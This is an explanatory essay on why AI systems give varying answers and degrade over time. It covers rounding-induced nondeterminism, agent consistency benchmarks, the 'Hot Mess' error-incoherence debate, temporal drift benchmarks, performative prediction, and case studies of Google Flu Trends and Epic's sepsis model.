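A model can answer the same question differently even when the wording, the data and the model stay the same. Experimenters measure this by giving the system identical tasks several times and comparing the results. They can check whether the outputs agree without knowing the right answers, which they need only to count errors.

### Random draws and rounding

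A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program that runs the model then usually picks one token at random (sampling) according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same question should produce the same answer.

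In practice, answers can still vary, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Horace He gives an extreme example in the AI company Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025):

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer loses the 0.1 when adding it to such a large number, because it can't store enough digits. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1. The rounding errors in a language model are usually much smaller, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one ranks higher.

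Something must also change the order of the additions between runs. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the change to the many parallel threads on a graphics chip, whose scheduling can vary. Horace He quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. When he repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on one chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

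According to He, the main cause of the variation in outputs is the number of other people using the service. A server processes requests in batches. With a large batch, each core of the chip can work out a whole sum alone. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user can see or control what the others are asking.

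He tested this by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

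The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the program ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after He had improved one component. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimising the program, so the slowdown may be reduced. The fix works only for a given chip and software version, so a different chip may still produce a different text.

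Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences can matter. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, varying the type of chip (two types), the number of chips (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). With the usual 16-bit numbers, the accuracy of one small reasoning model (a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers) on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. With 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits, the standard deviation was zero.

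Rounding made the score on this set of 30 problems vary about as much as the percentage of heads in 30 coin tosses, which has a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points. This was one of the largest effects reported. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Rounding can therefore change many individual answers without much changing the average over a large set.

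Reasoning models varied more than the others, partly because their two most likely next words often have nearly equal probabilities. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one configuration, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once two answers differ by a word, the model predicts the rest of each from different text, and longer answers have more room to diverge. Yuan and colleagues recommend either using 32-bit arithmetic or sampling many runs and reporting error bars. They also offer a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

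### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues ran AI agents repeatedly on the same tasks. These agents are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a database. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web searches and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

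Every agent attempted every task five times, so the consistency score (2p − 1)² of a task with success rate p can take only three values.

| Successful runs out of five | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5, or 0 | 1, or 0 | 1 |
| 4, or 1 | 0.8, or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3, or 2 | 0.6, or 0.4 | 0.04 |

An agent that succeeds at a task four times out of five loses almost two thirds of the consistency score for that task. Agents with the same accuracy can get very different scores. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of its tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five on every task scores 0.04. The ICML 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this score, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint may be wrong.

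Running each task only five times makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should have a consistency score of 0, but it will sometimes succeed or fail all five times by luck. Its measured score would average 0.2 over many tasks.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task. In other runs, they made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20% or changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model also reviewed the τ-bench transcripts for broken rules, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

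| Property | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes | Little improvement, still low |
| Calibration | Clearly better |
| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench; no better on GAIA, and worse for some of the newest |
| Obeying rules (τ-bench) | Fewer violations |
| Coping with rewording | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Coping with faults and new formats | Most models near the maximum |

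The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The computing resources they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can differ more. The study's overall score, which combines consistency, robustness and confidence, rose moderately on τ-bench over 24 months and hardly at all on GAIA.

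The consistency comparison between older and newer models is not quite fair. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so that any variation had to come from sources such as rounding. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so they ran with their suppliers' default settings, which may include random sampling. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so some of their inconsistency may come from that sampling. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that users who get better accuracy from a higher temperature may see less consistency than these tests suggest.

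In this work, "predictability" means how well an agent's own stated confidence matches its success, not how well an outside observer can forecast that success. The summary measure is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails scores 0.97. The score therefore reflects how well confidence separates successes from failures, as well as calibration.

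Some of the poor calibration came from errors in the benchmark's answer key. On the full set of 50 airline tasks, an agent could be confident and right but still be marked wrong. Removing the faulty tasks noticeably improved calibration but did not reliably improve consistency.

### How far the agent scores can be trusted

Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They reply that current agents are far from that point, and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. The reply is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with their description of the measures as independent of accuracy. If an agent's average success rate is a, its consistency score cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². At 90% accuracy the score is at least 0.64, however the failures are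 spread, so consistency has to rise once accuracy is high enough. This makes the small gains in consistency more notable, because rising accuracy should eventually have raised the score by itself.

They also discuss whether consistency is always desirable. A person who asks for birthday party ideas does not want the same list every time, and an agent that varies its approach may get around an unexpected obstacle. They therefore let users weight the measures or drop some.

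Reliability engineers ask for more than repeated runs. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. That evidence, they add, may expire whenever somebody changes the prompt, the model or a tool. For a bridge or a pump, engineers state the probability that it will work for a given time under given conditions. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an agent that may meet any web page or request. Rabanser and colleagues concede this and call their scores a working measure. These scores can rank agents on the same 191 tasks, but an airline can't use them to predict how many of next month's refunds will go wrong.

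### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A consistency score mixes repeated success with repeated failure. To look at failures in particular, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average output and the right one, and variance is how much individual outputs scatter around that average. Statisticians usually measure both across repeated trainings of a model, but Hägele and colleagues measure them across many runs of one trained model. They define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance.

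In their programming experiments, they recorded a 1 for each test the model's code passed and a 0 for each test it failed. Suppose the model attempts the same programming task ten times, and its code passes test A in six runs and test B in none.

| | Test A | Test B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Bias² | 0.4² = 0.16 | 1² = 1 | 1.16 |
| Variance | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
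| Error | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The error-incoherence is 0.24 / 1.40, or 17%. Most of the error comes from test B, which the model fails in the same way every time. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a logarithmic version of the split and report that the squared version gave similar results.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, normally with at least 30 runs per question. Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the link. To check this, the researchers divided the runs on each science question or programming task at the median length. The longer runs still showed clearly more incoherence, although accuracy was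 about the same in both halves. By contrast, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all but one model.

The effect of model size was mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the latter trend noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. In this artificial task, bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

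Combining several runs reduces variance. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and the bias stayed the same. For test A in the example, averaging groups of four would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and leave the bias² at 0.16. The error would fall from 0.40 to 0.22, and further averaging could not bring it below 0.16.

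Most users need a single answer and would take a majority vote across runs. If a model is right in 60% of runs on a yes-or-no question, the majority of 25 independent runs is right about 85% of the time, but this falls to about 15% if the model is right in only 40% of runs. In the second case, voting makes the error more consistent. Hägele and colleagues add that repetition is often impractical when a system acts in the world. For example, an agent can't send the same payment 25 times and combine the results.

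### The argument over incoherence

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The forum user RobertM disputed this inference in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). One of his objections is that the share of error due to variance does not measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and an even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent although it hardly ever fails, and a broken model that gives the same output to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

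The arithmetic for a single pass-or-fail test supports his point. If the code passes in a fraction p of the runs, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence equals p. A model that improves from 60% to 99% on the test therefore becomes more "incoherent", even though its results vary less between runs. But by the same arithmetic, error-incoherence should fall when models fail more often, so this doesn't explain why it rose on longer and harder questions.

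Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure deliberately describes only what a model's failures are like, not how often they occur. He thinks it would be good news if a model's rare errors were not all in the same direction. He also apologised for the accompanying blog post, parts of which he called sloppy. In another reply, the team accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

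The evidence on model size is mixed. RobertM argues that in most experiments, coherence stayed level or improved as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein counts two settings out of three in which more intelligent systems made less coherent errors. But one of those is the artificial task with small networks, and the other is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. The third setting tested real language models of different sizes, and the results depended on difficulty. Those tests are weak evidence for any prediction about much more capable systems.

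*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer runs are more incoherent but doubts that this reveals anything about the models. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can make several look plausible. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers no matter who did the reasoning. The experiment that divides runs at the median length cannot exclude this explanation, because it compares short and long arguments about the same question. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the incoherence measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

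These objections weaken the conclusions about future AI more than they weaken the practical finding. A user who sees an unusually long chain of reasoning has some reason to run the question again, whether the variation comes from the model or the question.

### Does variation make a system unpredictable?

A system's average accuracy can be predictable even if it answers the same question differently each time. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of success on each of 10,000 independent tasks. The expected number of successes is 7,000, with a standard deviation of about 46, so the model's accuracy will almost certainly be between 68.5% and 71.5%. Its operator can therefore plan for about 3,000 failures without knowing which tasks will fail, as long as the supplier doesn't replace the model and the tasks stay similar.

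Variation between runs limits how well a forecaster can predict an individual output, as with a toss of a biased coin. But repeated runs can show that the chance of success is, say, 70%. Variation within a known range is much easier to plan for than a single surprise, because someone who knows the range can decide to check every result or buy a better system.

Removing the variation between runs makes a system's answers repeatable, but its users may still have no idea how it will answer a new question. After He's change to the order of additions, one could predict the text about Feynman by running the same request beforehand. That works only if the exact request is known in advance, and a small rewording could still produce a different answer, as happened in the experiments with altered prompts.

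Repeatable errors can also do more harm than independent ones. Suppose each of 1,000 customers asks a service a question three times, and 1% of the answers are wrong. If the errors are independent from run to run, each customer has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting two or more wrong answers, so probably none of the 1,000 will. If the errors are repeatable, ten customers get the wrong answer all three times, and asking again makes them more confident in it.

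The same thing happens when one model checks another. Two checks that each miss 1 in 100 errors will together miss 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, but still 1 in 100 if they miss the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against simply multiplying failure rates.

Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent that fails on the same tasks every time, because engineers can identify those tasks and repair the agent or keep it away from them. This reasoning applies when someone eventually learns the right answer. If nobody does, disagreement between runs may be the only warning of a mistake, and a system that makes the same mistake every time produces no disagreement.

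## Change over time: archived data and feedback from a model's own use

Measuring drift requires data from different times. A researcher who does not want to wait years can use an archive of dated records. She trains a model on the records up to the end of 2013, say, and tests it, without retraining, on those of 2014, 2015 and each later year. A plot of accuracy against the model's age shows how quickly it would have gone out of date if it had gone into use then.

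The usual held-out test hides this. If she shuffles the records from all years and sets aside a tenth at random, the model trains on most of the 2019 records before she tests it on the rest. The test then measures how well the model fills gaps in a period it has already seen, but its users need it for future periods.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, compared the two designs on data about how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target molecules. When they trained a model on data from 2013 to 2016, its predictions for the next four years had a correlation of 0.36 with the true values. When the training data came from all eight years, the correlation was 0.72.

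Researchers can also track a model's score over short windows. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* describes language models trained on radiology reports from 2017 to recognise neck fractures. The tests covered 2018 to 2022 in 90-day windows, as the patients' ages, the share of fractures and the software versions changed. One small model averaged 0.615 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed fractures and false alarms, with a standard deviation of 0.100 between windows. A different training method raised the average to 0.750 and reduced the standard deviation to 0.084. Even with that method, the score in one window would have been a rough guide to the score in the next.

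### Six tasks before and after a cut-off date

Yao and colleagues left the drug data out of their main benchmark because they wanted gradual changes. The table gives the results of ordinary training on each of the benchmark's six tasks.

| Task | Same years as training | Later years | Later years, after training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of pupils in school portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
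| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Death in hospital (AUC × 100) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Section of a news article, from its headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Subject of a scientific preprint, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

Scores on later years are lower in every row, by 11.5 points on average, or about 15% of the starting score. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which matches neither figure.

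Training on data from all the years recovered most of the loss in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, predicting a return to hospital, it made the score worse. In the other five, the model therefore did worse on later cases mostly because it had lacked examples from their time, not because those cases were harder. This inference holds only if the mixed training data did not contain the test cases.

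The benchmark cannot show how common such losses are, because Yao and colleagues accepted a data set only if accuracy on it dropped substantially. Accuracy also did not always fall steadily as the time between the training and test data grew. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 were more accurate on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

Yao and colleagues also tried 13 training methods, including several designed for changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. Updating the model period by period raised accuracy on preprint titles from 46% to 50%, but lowered it on satellite images from 54% to 44%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had earlier found similarly little advantage over ordinary training for data from different sources.

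### What counts as degradation

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested models that forecast numbers. Their 32 data sets covered the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, flight delays at 15 American airports, the closing prices of 11 shares, and delays at four outpatient clinics. They combined each data set with four standard types of model, from linear regression to a neural network. For each of the 128 combinations, they chose a starting date and a model age at random 20,000 times, trained the model on the year before the starting date, and calculated

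relative error = mean squared error at that age / mean squared error at the start

The paper reports that models degraded in 91% of the combinations, but it does not state how far the error had to rise to count, so a reader cannot tell whether a rise of 5% was enough. Elsewhere, it treats a model as accurate while its relative error is below 2, but this standard is stricter for some models than for others. All the models at first accounted for between 70% and 90% of the variation in the outcome. If the error doubles and the variation stays the same, a model that started at 90% still accounts for 80%, but one that started at 70% accounts for only 40%.

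The 91% is also a poor estimate for models in general, since 26 of the 32 data sets concern airports or shares. One storm can delay flights at many airports, and a market crash lowers most share prices at once, so these amount to far fewer than 26 independent tests.

Vela and colleagues conclude that model ageing is a distinct phenomenon that changes in the data can trigger but not fully explain. Their evidence is that a neural network became badly inaccurate after about a year on data where a linear model stayed accurate. This shows that two models can respond differently to the same change, but not that a model can age without any change in the data. The expected error of a frozen model depends only on the model and the distribution of cases, so it can rise only if the distribution changes. Vela and colleagues chose data without abrupt jumps in the outcome, but the link between inputs and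 outcome can change (concept shift) even while the outcome follows its usual course.

A slow and visible change may also be enough to make a model fail. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so, unlike a linear model, it cannot forecast a share price above the highest one in that data.

The shapes of the error curves are more useful than the 91% figure. Some errors rose and fell over a year, so a model could do worse at six months than at twelve. Neural networks trained on three months of weather data showed this pattern more strongly than those trained on a full year. In other cases the median error stayed low but the spread between simulated deployments widened, so the median became an increasingly poor predictor of the error in any one deployment.

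### Do some networks age more slowly?

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, asked whether a network's design affects how fast it ages. The networks had to identify the sex of pupils in school portraits (1905–2013), the star ratings of Amazon reviews (2014–2023), and which of seven subjects scientific preprints belonged to (2000–2025).

They recorded the results in what they call temporal drift matrices. Each row is a model trained on everything up to some period, and each column is a period on which they tested it. With three periods and invented numbers, a matrix might look like this:

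| Trained on | Tested on period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Periods 1–2 | 89% | 92% | 84% |
| Periods 1–3 | 88% | 91% | 94% |

Accuracy on the diagonal, where each model is tested on held-out cases from its latest training period, averages 92%. Accuracy to the right of the diagonal, on periods after training, averages 78%, so the decay is 14 points. The real matrices had 104 yearly periods for the portraits, 20 half-years for the reviews and 26 years for the preprints.

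Some of the networks learned the task from scratch. Others used encoders that other developers had pretrained on large general collections. Holzinger and Colletti kept the weights of these encoders fixed and trained only a small final layer.

| Networks tested on portraits | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy on later years | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six convolutional and residual networks | 87–93% | 75–79% | 12–14 points |
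| Nine frozen encoders | 66–80% | 58–71% | 8–10 points |

Convolutional and residual networks build their answers from small local details. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the details that best separate male from female portraits in one period are also the first to lose their meaning as hairstyles and clothing change. They see a trade-off in which frozen encoders start out less accurate but decline more steadily. They advise engineers to consider how long a model must last before retraining, as well as how accurate it is when new.

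For the portraits, however, the frozen encoders' steadier decline doesn't help the user, because they are less accurate on later years too. The accuracy curves cross only at distances in time where every model is close to guessing. A weaker model also has less accuracy to lose. Guessing gets 50% right, so a network that starts at 93% can fall by 43 points before it does no better than guessing, while one that starts at 66% can fall by only 16. The convolutional and residual networks lost about a third of their lead over guessing, while eight of the nine frozen encoders lost between 39% and 50% of theirs.

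The averages also depend heavily on models with little training data, because a model trained up to an early year has many later years to be tested on. About three quarters of the later-year cells belong to models trained on the first half of the timeline or less. The pattern can change at a single cut-off year. Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21 points and the convolutional networks lost 17.

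In the review data, the squared error of the best recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, rose from 0.68 to 0.80 on later reviews. The steadiest frozen encoder's error rose only from 0.81 to 0.85, but it was still higher than the recurrent network's. Steadier models did better once, when the training data covered only the first half of 2014. In that case, the recurrent networks ended with an average error of 1.10, against 0.99 for simple networks that ignore word order. With training data up to the first half of 2017, the recurrent networks again had the lower error.

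The preprints showed no trade-off. Most networks lost about three points of AUC whatever their design, and two frozen encoders lost the most, 6.5 and 7.3 points. This test was also easier than a real forecast, because all the networks trained on text used word representations from RoBERTa, a language model published in 2019. A model "trained up to 2000" therefore had indirect access to the vocabulary of later years.

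### An outdated model or harder cases

Lower accuracy on later data may mean that the model is out of date, in which case retraining should help. It may also mean that the later cases are harder for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by comparing the old model with a fresh one:

accuracy kept = old model's accuracy on later data / accuracy of a model trained on that later data

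Iovine and colleagues' main example again uses the school portraits. Around 1970, a network was right about 99% of the time on portraits from its own period and 77% on later ones. It kept about 90% of a fresh model's accuracy, so the fresh model would have scored only about 77 / 0.9 = 86%. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 would then be due to harder portraits and 9 to the age of the model. They argue that much of what looks like a persistent failure to generalise may be harder data or a delay in adapting. On satellite images, though, the six methods they compared kept only 43% to 80% of a fresh model's accuracy, so the models' age mattered a good deal there.

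*Wild-Time* reports a different result for the portraits. A model trained on all the years scored 94.6% on those after 1970, so harder data explains only about 3 of the 18 lost points. One reason for the disagreement may be that the *Wild-Time* average runs to 2013, while the example from Iovine and colleagues concerns one difficult stretch. Holzinger and Colletti's results fit this, since most of their models trained up to 1978 did better on later portraits than on those of 1978. Another reason may be that a fresh model trained on a single year has few portraits to learn from. If it does badly for that reason, the old model appears little affected by age in comparison.

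Iovine and colleagues also measure how long a model stays useful. One model that they kept updating on satellite images stayed above 60% of a fresh model's accuracy for 5.1 years on average, but few users would accept a loss of up to 40%. They also report that drift becomes detectable after about six years for most methods, and suggest this is a common limit. But for the updated model, eight of the ten values behind the average drift-detection time are a placeholder of 7, used when the test detected no drift in the six years it could observe. The six-year limit may therefore reflect the length of the test more than the models.

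### Predictions that change the data

In all these tests, the model had no effect on the later data. But a model can affect later data once people act on its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk further. If the bank doesn't notice this effect, it will see only that its data have shifted.

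Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution of ordinary learning theory with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on a model with coefficients θ. The quantity to minimise, which they call the performative risk, is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on cases from D(θ)

Changing θ now changes both the predictions and the cases. The bank's natural response is to retrain on the new data, but using the new model changes the data again. To see whether this ever settles, suppose that 10% of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no defaults, and that each percentage point in the current prediction adds b points to the next default rate:

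next = 10 + b × current

The bank starts with a prediction of 0 and after each round adopts the latest default rate as its new prediction.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.7 |
| b = 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 99.3 |

With b = 0.5, the prediction approaches 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Each round halves the remaining distance. With b = 1.2, each step is larger than the last, and the rule soon gives a default rate above 100%, so in reality something else would have to limit the rise.

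Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges to a stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged, under three conditions. A small change in the model must have a small enough effect on the data, and the loss must be smooth and curve upwards strongly enough around its minimum. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that this approach makes assumptions about how smoothly the data respond instead of modelling what the people involved want.

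A stable model can still be a bad choice. When the bank predicts 20%, it is exactly right and its data have stopped shifting, but twice as many borrowers default as would if it predicted zero.

Stability does not guarantee the lowest loss either. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on the prediction. Suppose that chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable prediction is 75%, at which the coin lands heads 75% of the time and the expected squared error is 0.1875. A prediction of 83.3% raises the true chance to 76.7%. This prediction is less well calibrated, but its expected squared error is only 0.1833, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A developer who minimises performative risk may therefore end up with a model that makes people more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber*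 (2021) shows that the gap between the stable loss and the lowest loss can be much larger, and that retraining can even settle on the model with the highest performative risk.

### The Lucas critique and evidence from the field

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) names economic forecasting as one inspiration for this work. The economist Robert Lucas had described the problem in 1976, arguing that a government cannot rely on relationships in past data to predict the effects of a new policy, because people formed their habits and expectations under the old one. For example, past data might show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. If the government then raises inflation to reduce unemployment, firms and workers come to expect it and build it into prices and wages, so unemployment may not fall.

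Lucas's point, in the notation of Perdomo and colleagues, is that the distribution depends on θ, where θ stands for the policy instead of the model. His remedy was to model the preferences and constraints that stay the same when policy changes. Perdomo and colleagues instead assume that the response to a given model stays the same, so using that model at two different times produces the same distribution. This assumption is doubtful where people learn, because a borrower who has worked out how a bank scores applications may respond differently the second time.

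Neither argument establishes how strong the feedback is in a given case, and if b is 0.01, a bank can ignore it. The standard historical example for Lucas is the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together in many countries, but oil prices also jumped in those years. The spammers' response to filters is a clearer case. Perdomo and colleagues list traffic forecasts, crime prediction and recommendations as further examples, but their experiment combines real initial data with a simulated response. A bank can't estimate b from its ordinary records, because a risky borrower who defaults on a high-interest loan might have defaulted on a low-interest one too. To measure b, the bank would have to vary some interest rates at random.

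### What a replay of the past leaves out

An archive records only one course of events. Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations for each combination, but their weather record covers only about ten winters, however often it is sampled. The hospital records in *Wild-Time* end in 2019, so no test on them could have shown how a model would perform during the Covid-19 pandemic a few months later.

Archives usually also leave out the effects of using the model being tested. The airlines in the flight data never acted on the forecasts from Vela and colleagues' models. If the airlines had used those forecasts to reschedule flights, the delays would have been different, and the forecasts might have looked less accurate because the airlines had avoided some of the predicted delays.

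An archive may also contain the effects of an earlier model. Suppose the bank with b = 0.5 has reached its stable prediction of 20% and keeps ten years of records. A researcher who replays them will find that a prediction of 20% was accurate every year, with no drift. She cannot learn from the records that the default rate would have been 10% if the bank had predicted no defaults.

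## Case reports: deployed systems that changed or failed

A case report follows one deployed system and compares what its makers expected with what somebody later measured. When the two differ, the world may have changed, or somebody may have changed the model or the software around it. If nothing changed, the original test may have been faulty, and the system may never have worked as well as people believed.

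### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), typically came out after a two-week delay, so a good estimate would have given health services more time to prepare.

In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's flu estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) showed that the problem was much older, as the estimate had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

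Part of the cause lies in how Google built the system. Its engineers screened 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points on past flu. Terms unrelated to flu could match well because they also peaked in winter. If the data points had been independent, the best of 50 million unrelated terms would have reached a correlation of only about 0.16 by chance. The engineers had to remove terms about high school basketball by hand. The resulting system was still partly a detector of winter, and it missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

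Google revised the model that year but also kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest further searches to users, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could increase flu searches even if no more people were ill. Lazer and colleagues think these changes are a more likely cause of the errors than the usual explanation, that alarming news stories made healthy people search for flu. A media panic could explain overestimates in one winter, but not for two years. Their evidence is indirect, because Google never published its 45 search terms. They found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's errors.

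A simple comparison would have revealed the weakness in Google's flu estimates, although nobody could have predicted exactly how a new search feature would affect them. By 2010, a study had found that the estimates were hardly better than a projection from the CDC's delayed figures. In the later period, the average error was 36% smaller than Google's for such a projection and 52% smaller when the two were combined, so the searches did contain useful information. One week's error also helped to predict the next, so Google could have corrected its estimates as the CDC's figures arrived.

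### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5, and this was substantially worse than Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged a third of the patients with sepsis and 17% of the others. For every 1,000 stays, that means roughly:

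| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 |

Only about one alert in eight was right, and two thirds of the sepsis patients never triggered one.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the model before using it. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's estimate that the model would have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These are probably the same patients as in the researchers' own figure of 7%, because 183 is about 7% of the roughly 2,700 stays with sepsis. Since 18% of all stays triggered an alert, staff would have had to look into about 38 stays with alerts to find each of these patients.

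The point about thresholds doesn't undermine the main finding, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed more.

The gap between Epic's results and Michigan's seems to come largely from how Epic first validated the model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to a doctor. Epic also included antibiotics among the model's inputs. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards may be correct but give her no new information. The X-ray networks that could detect a collapsed lung from the tube used to treat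 it had a similar problem.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

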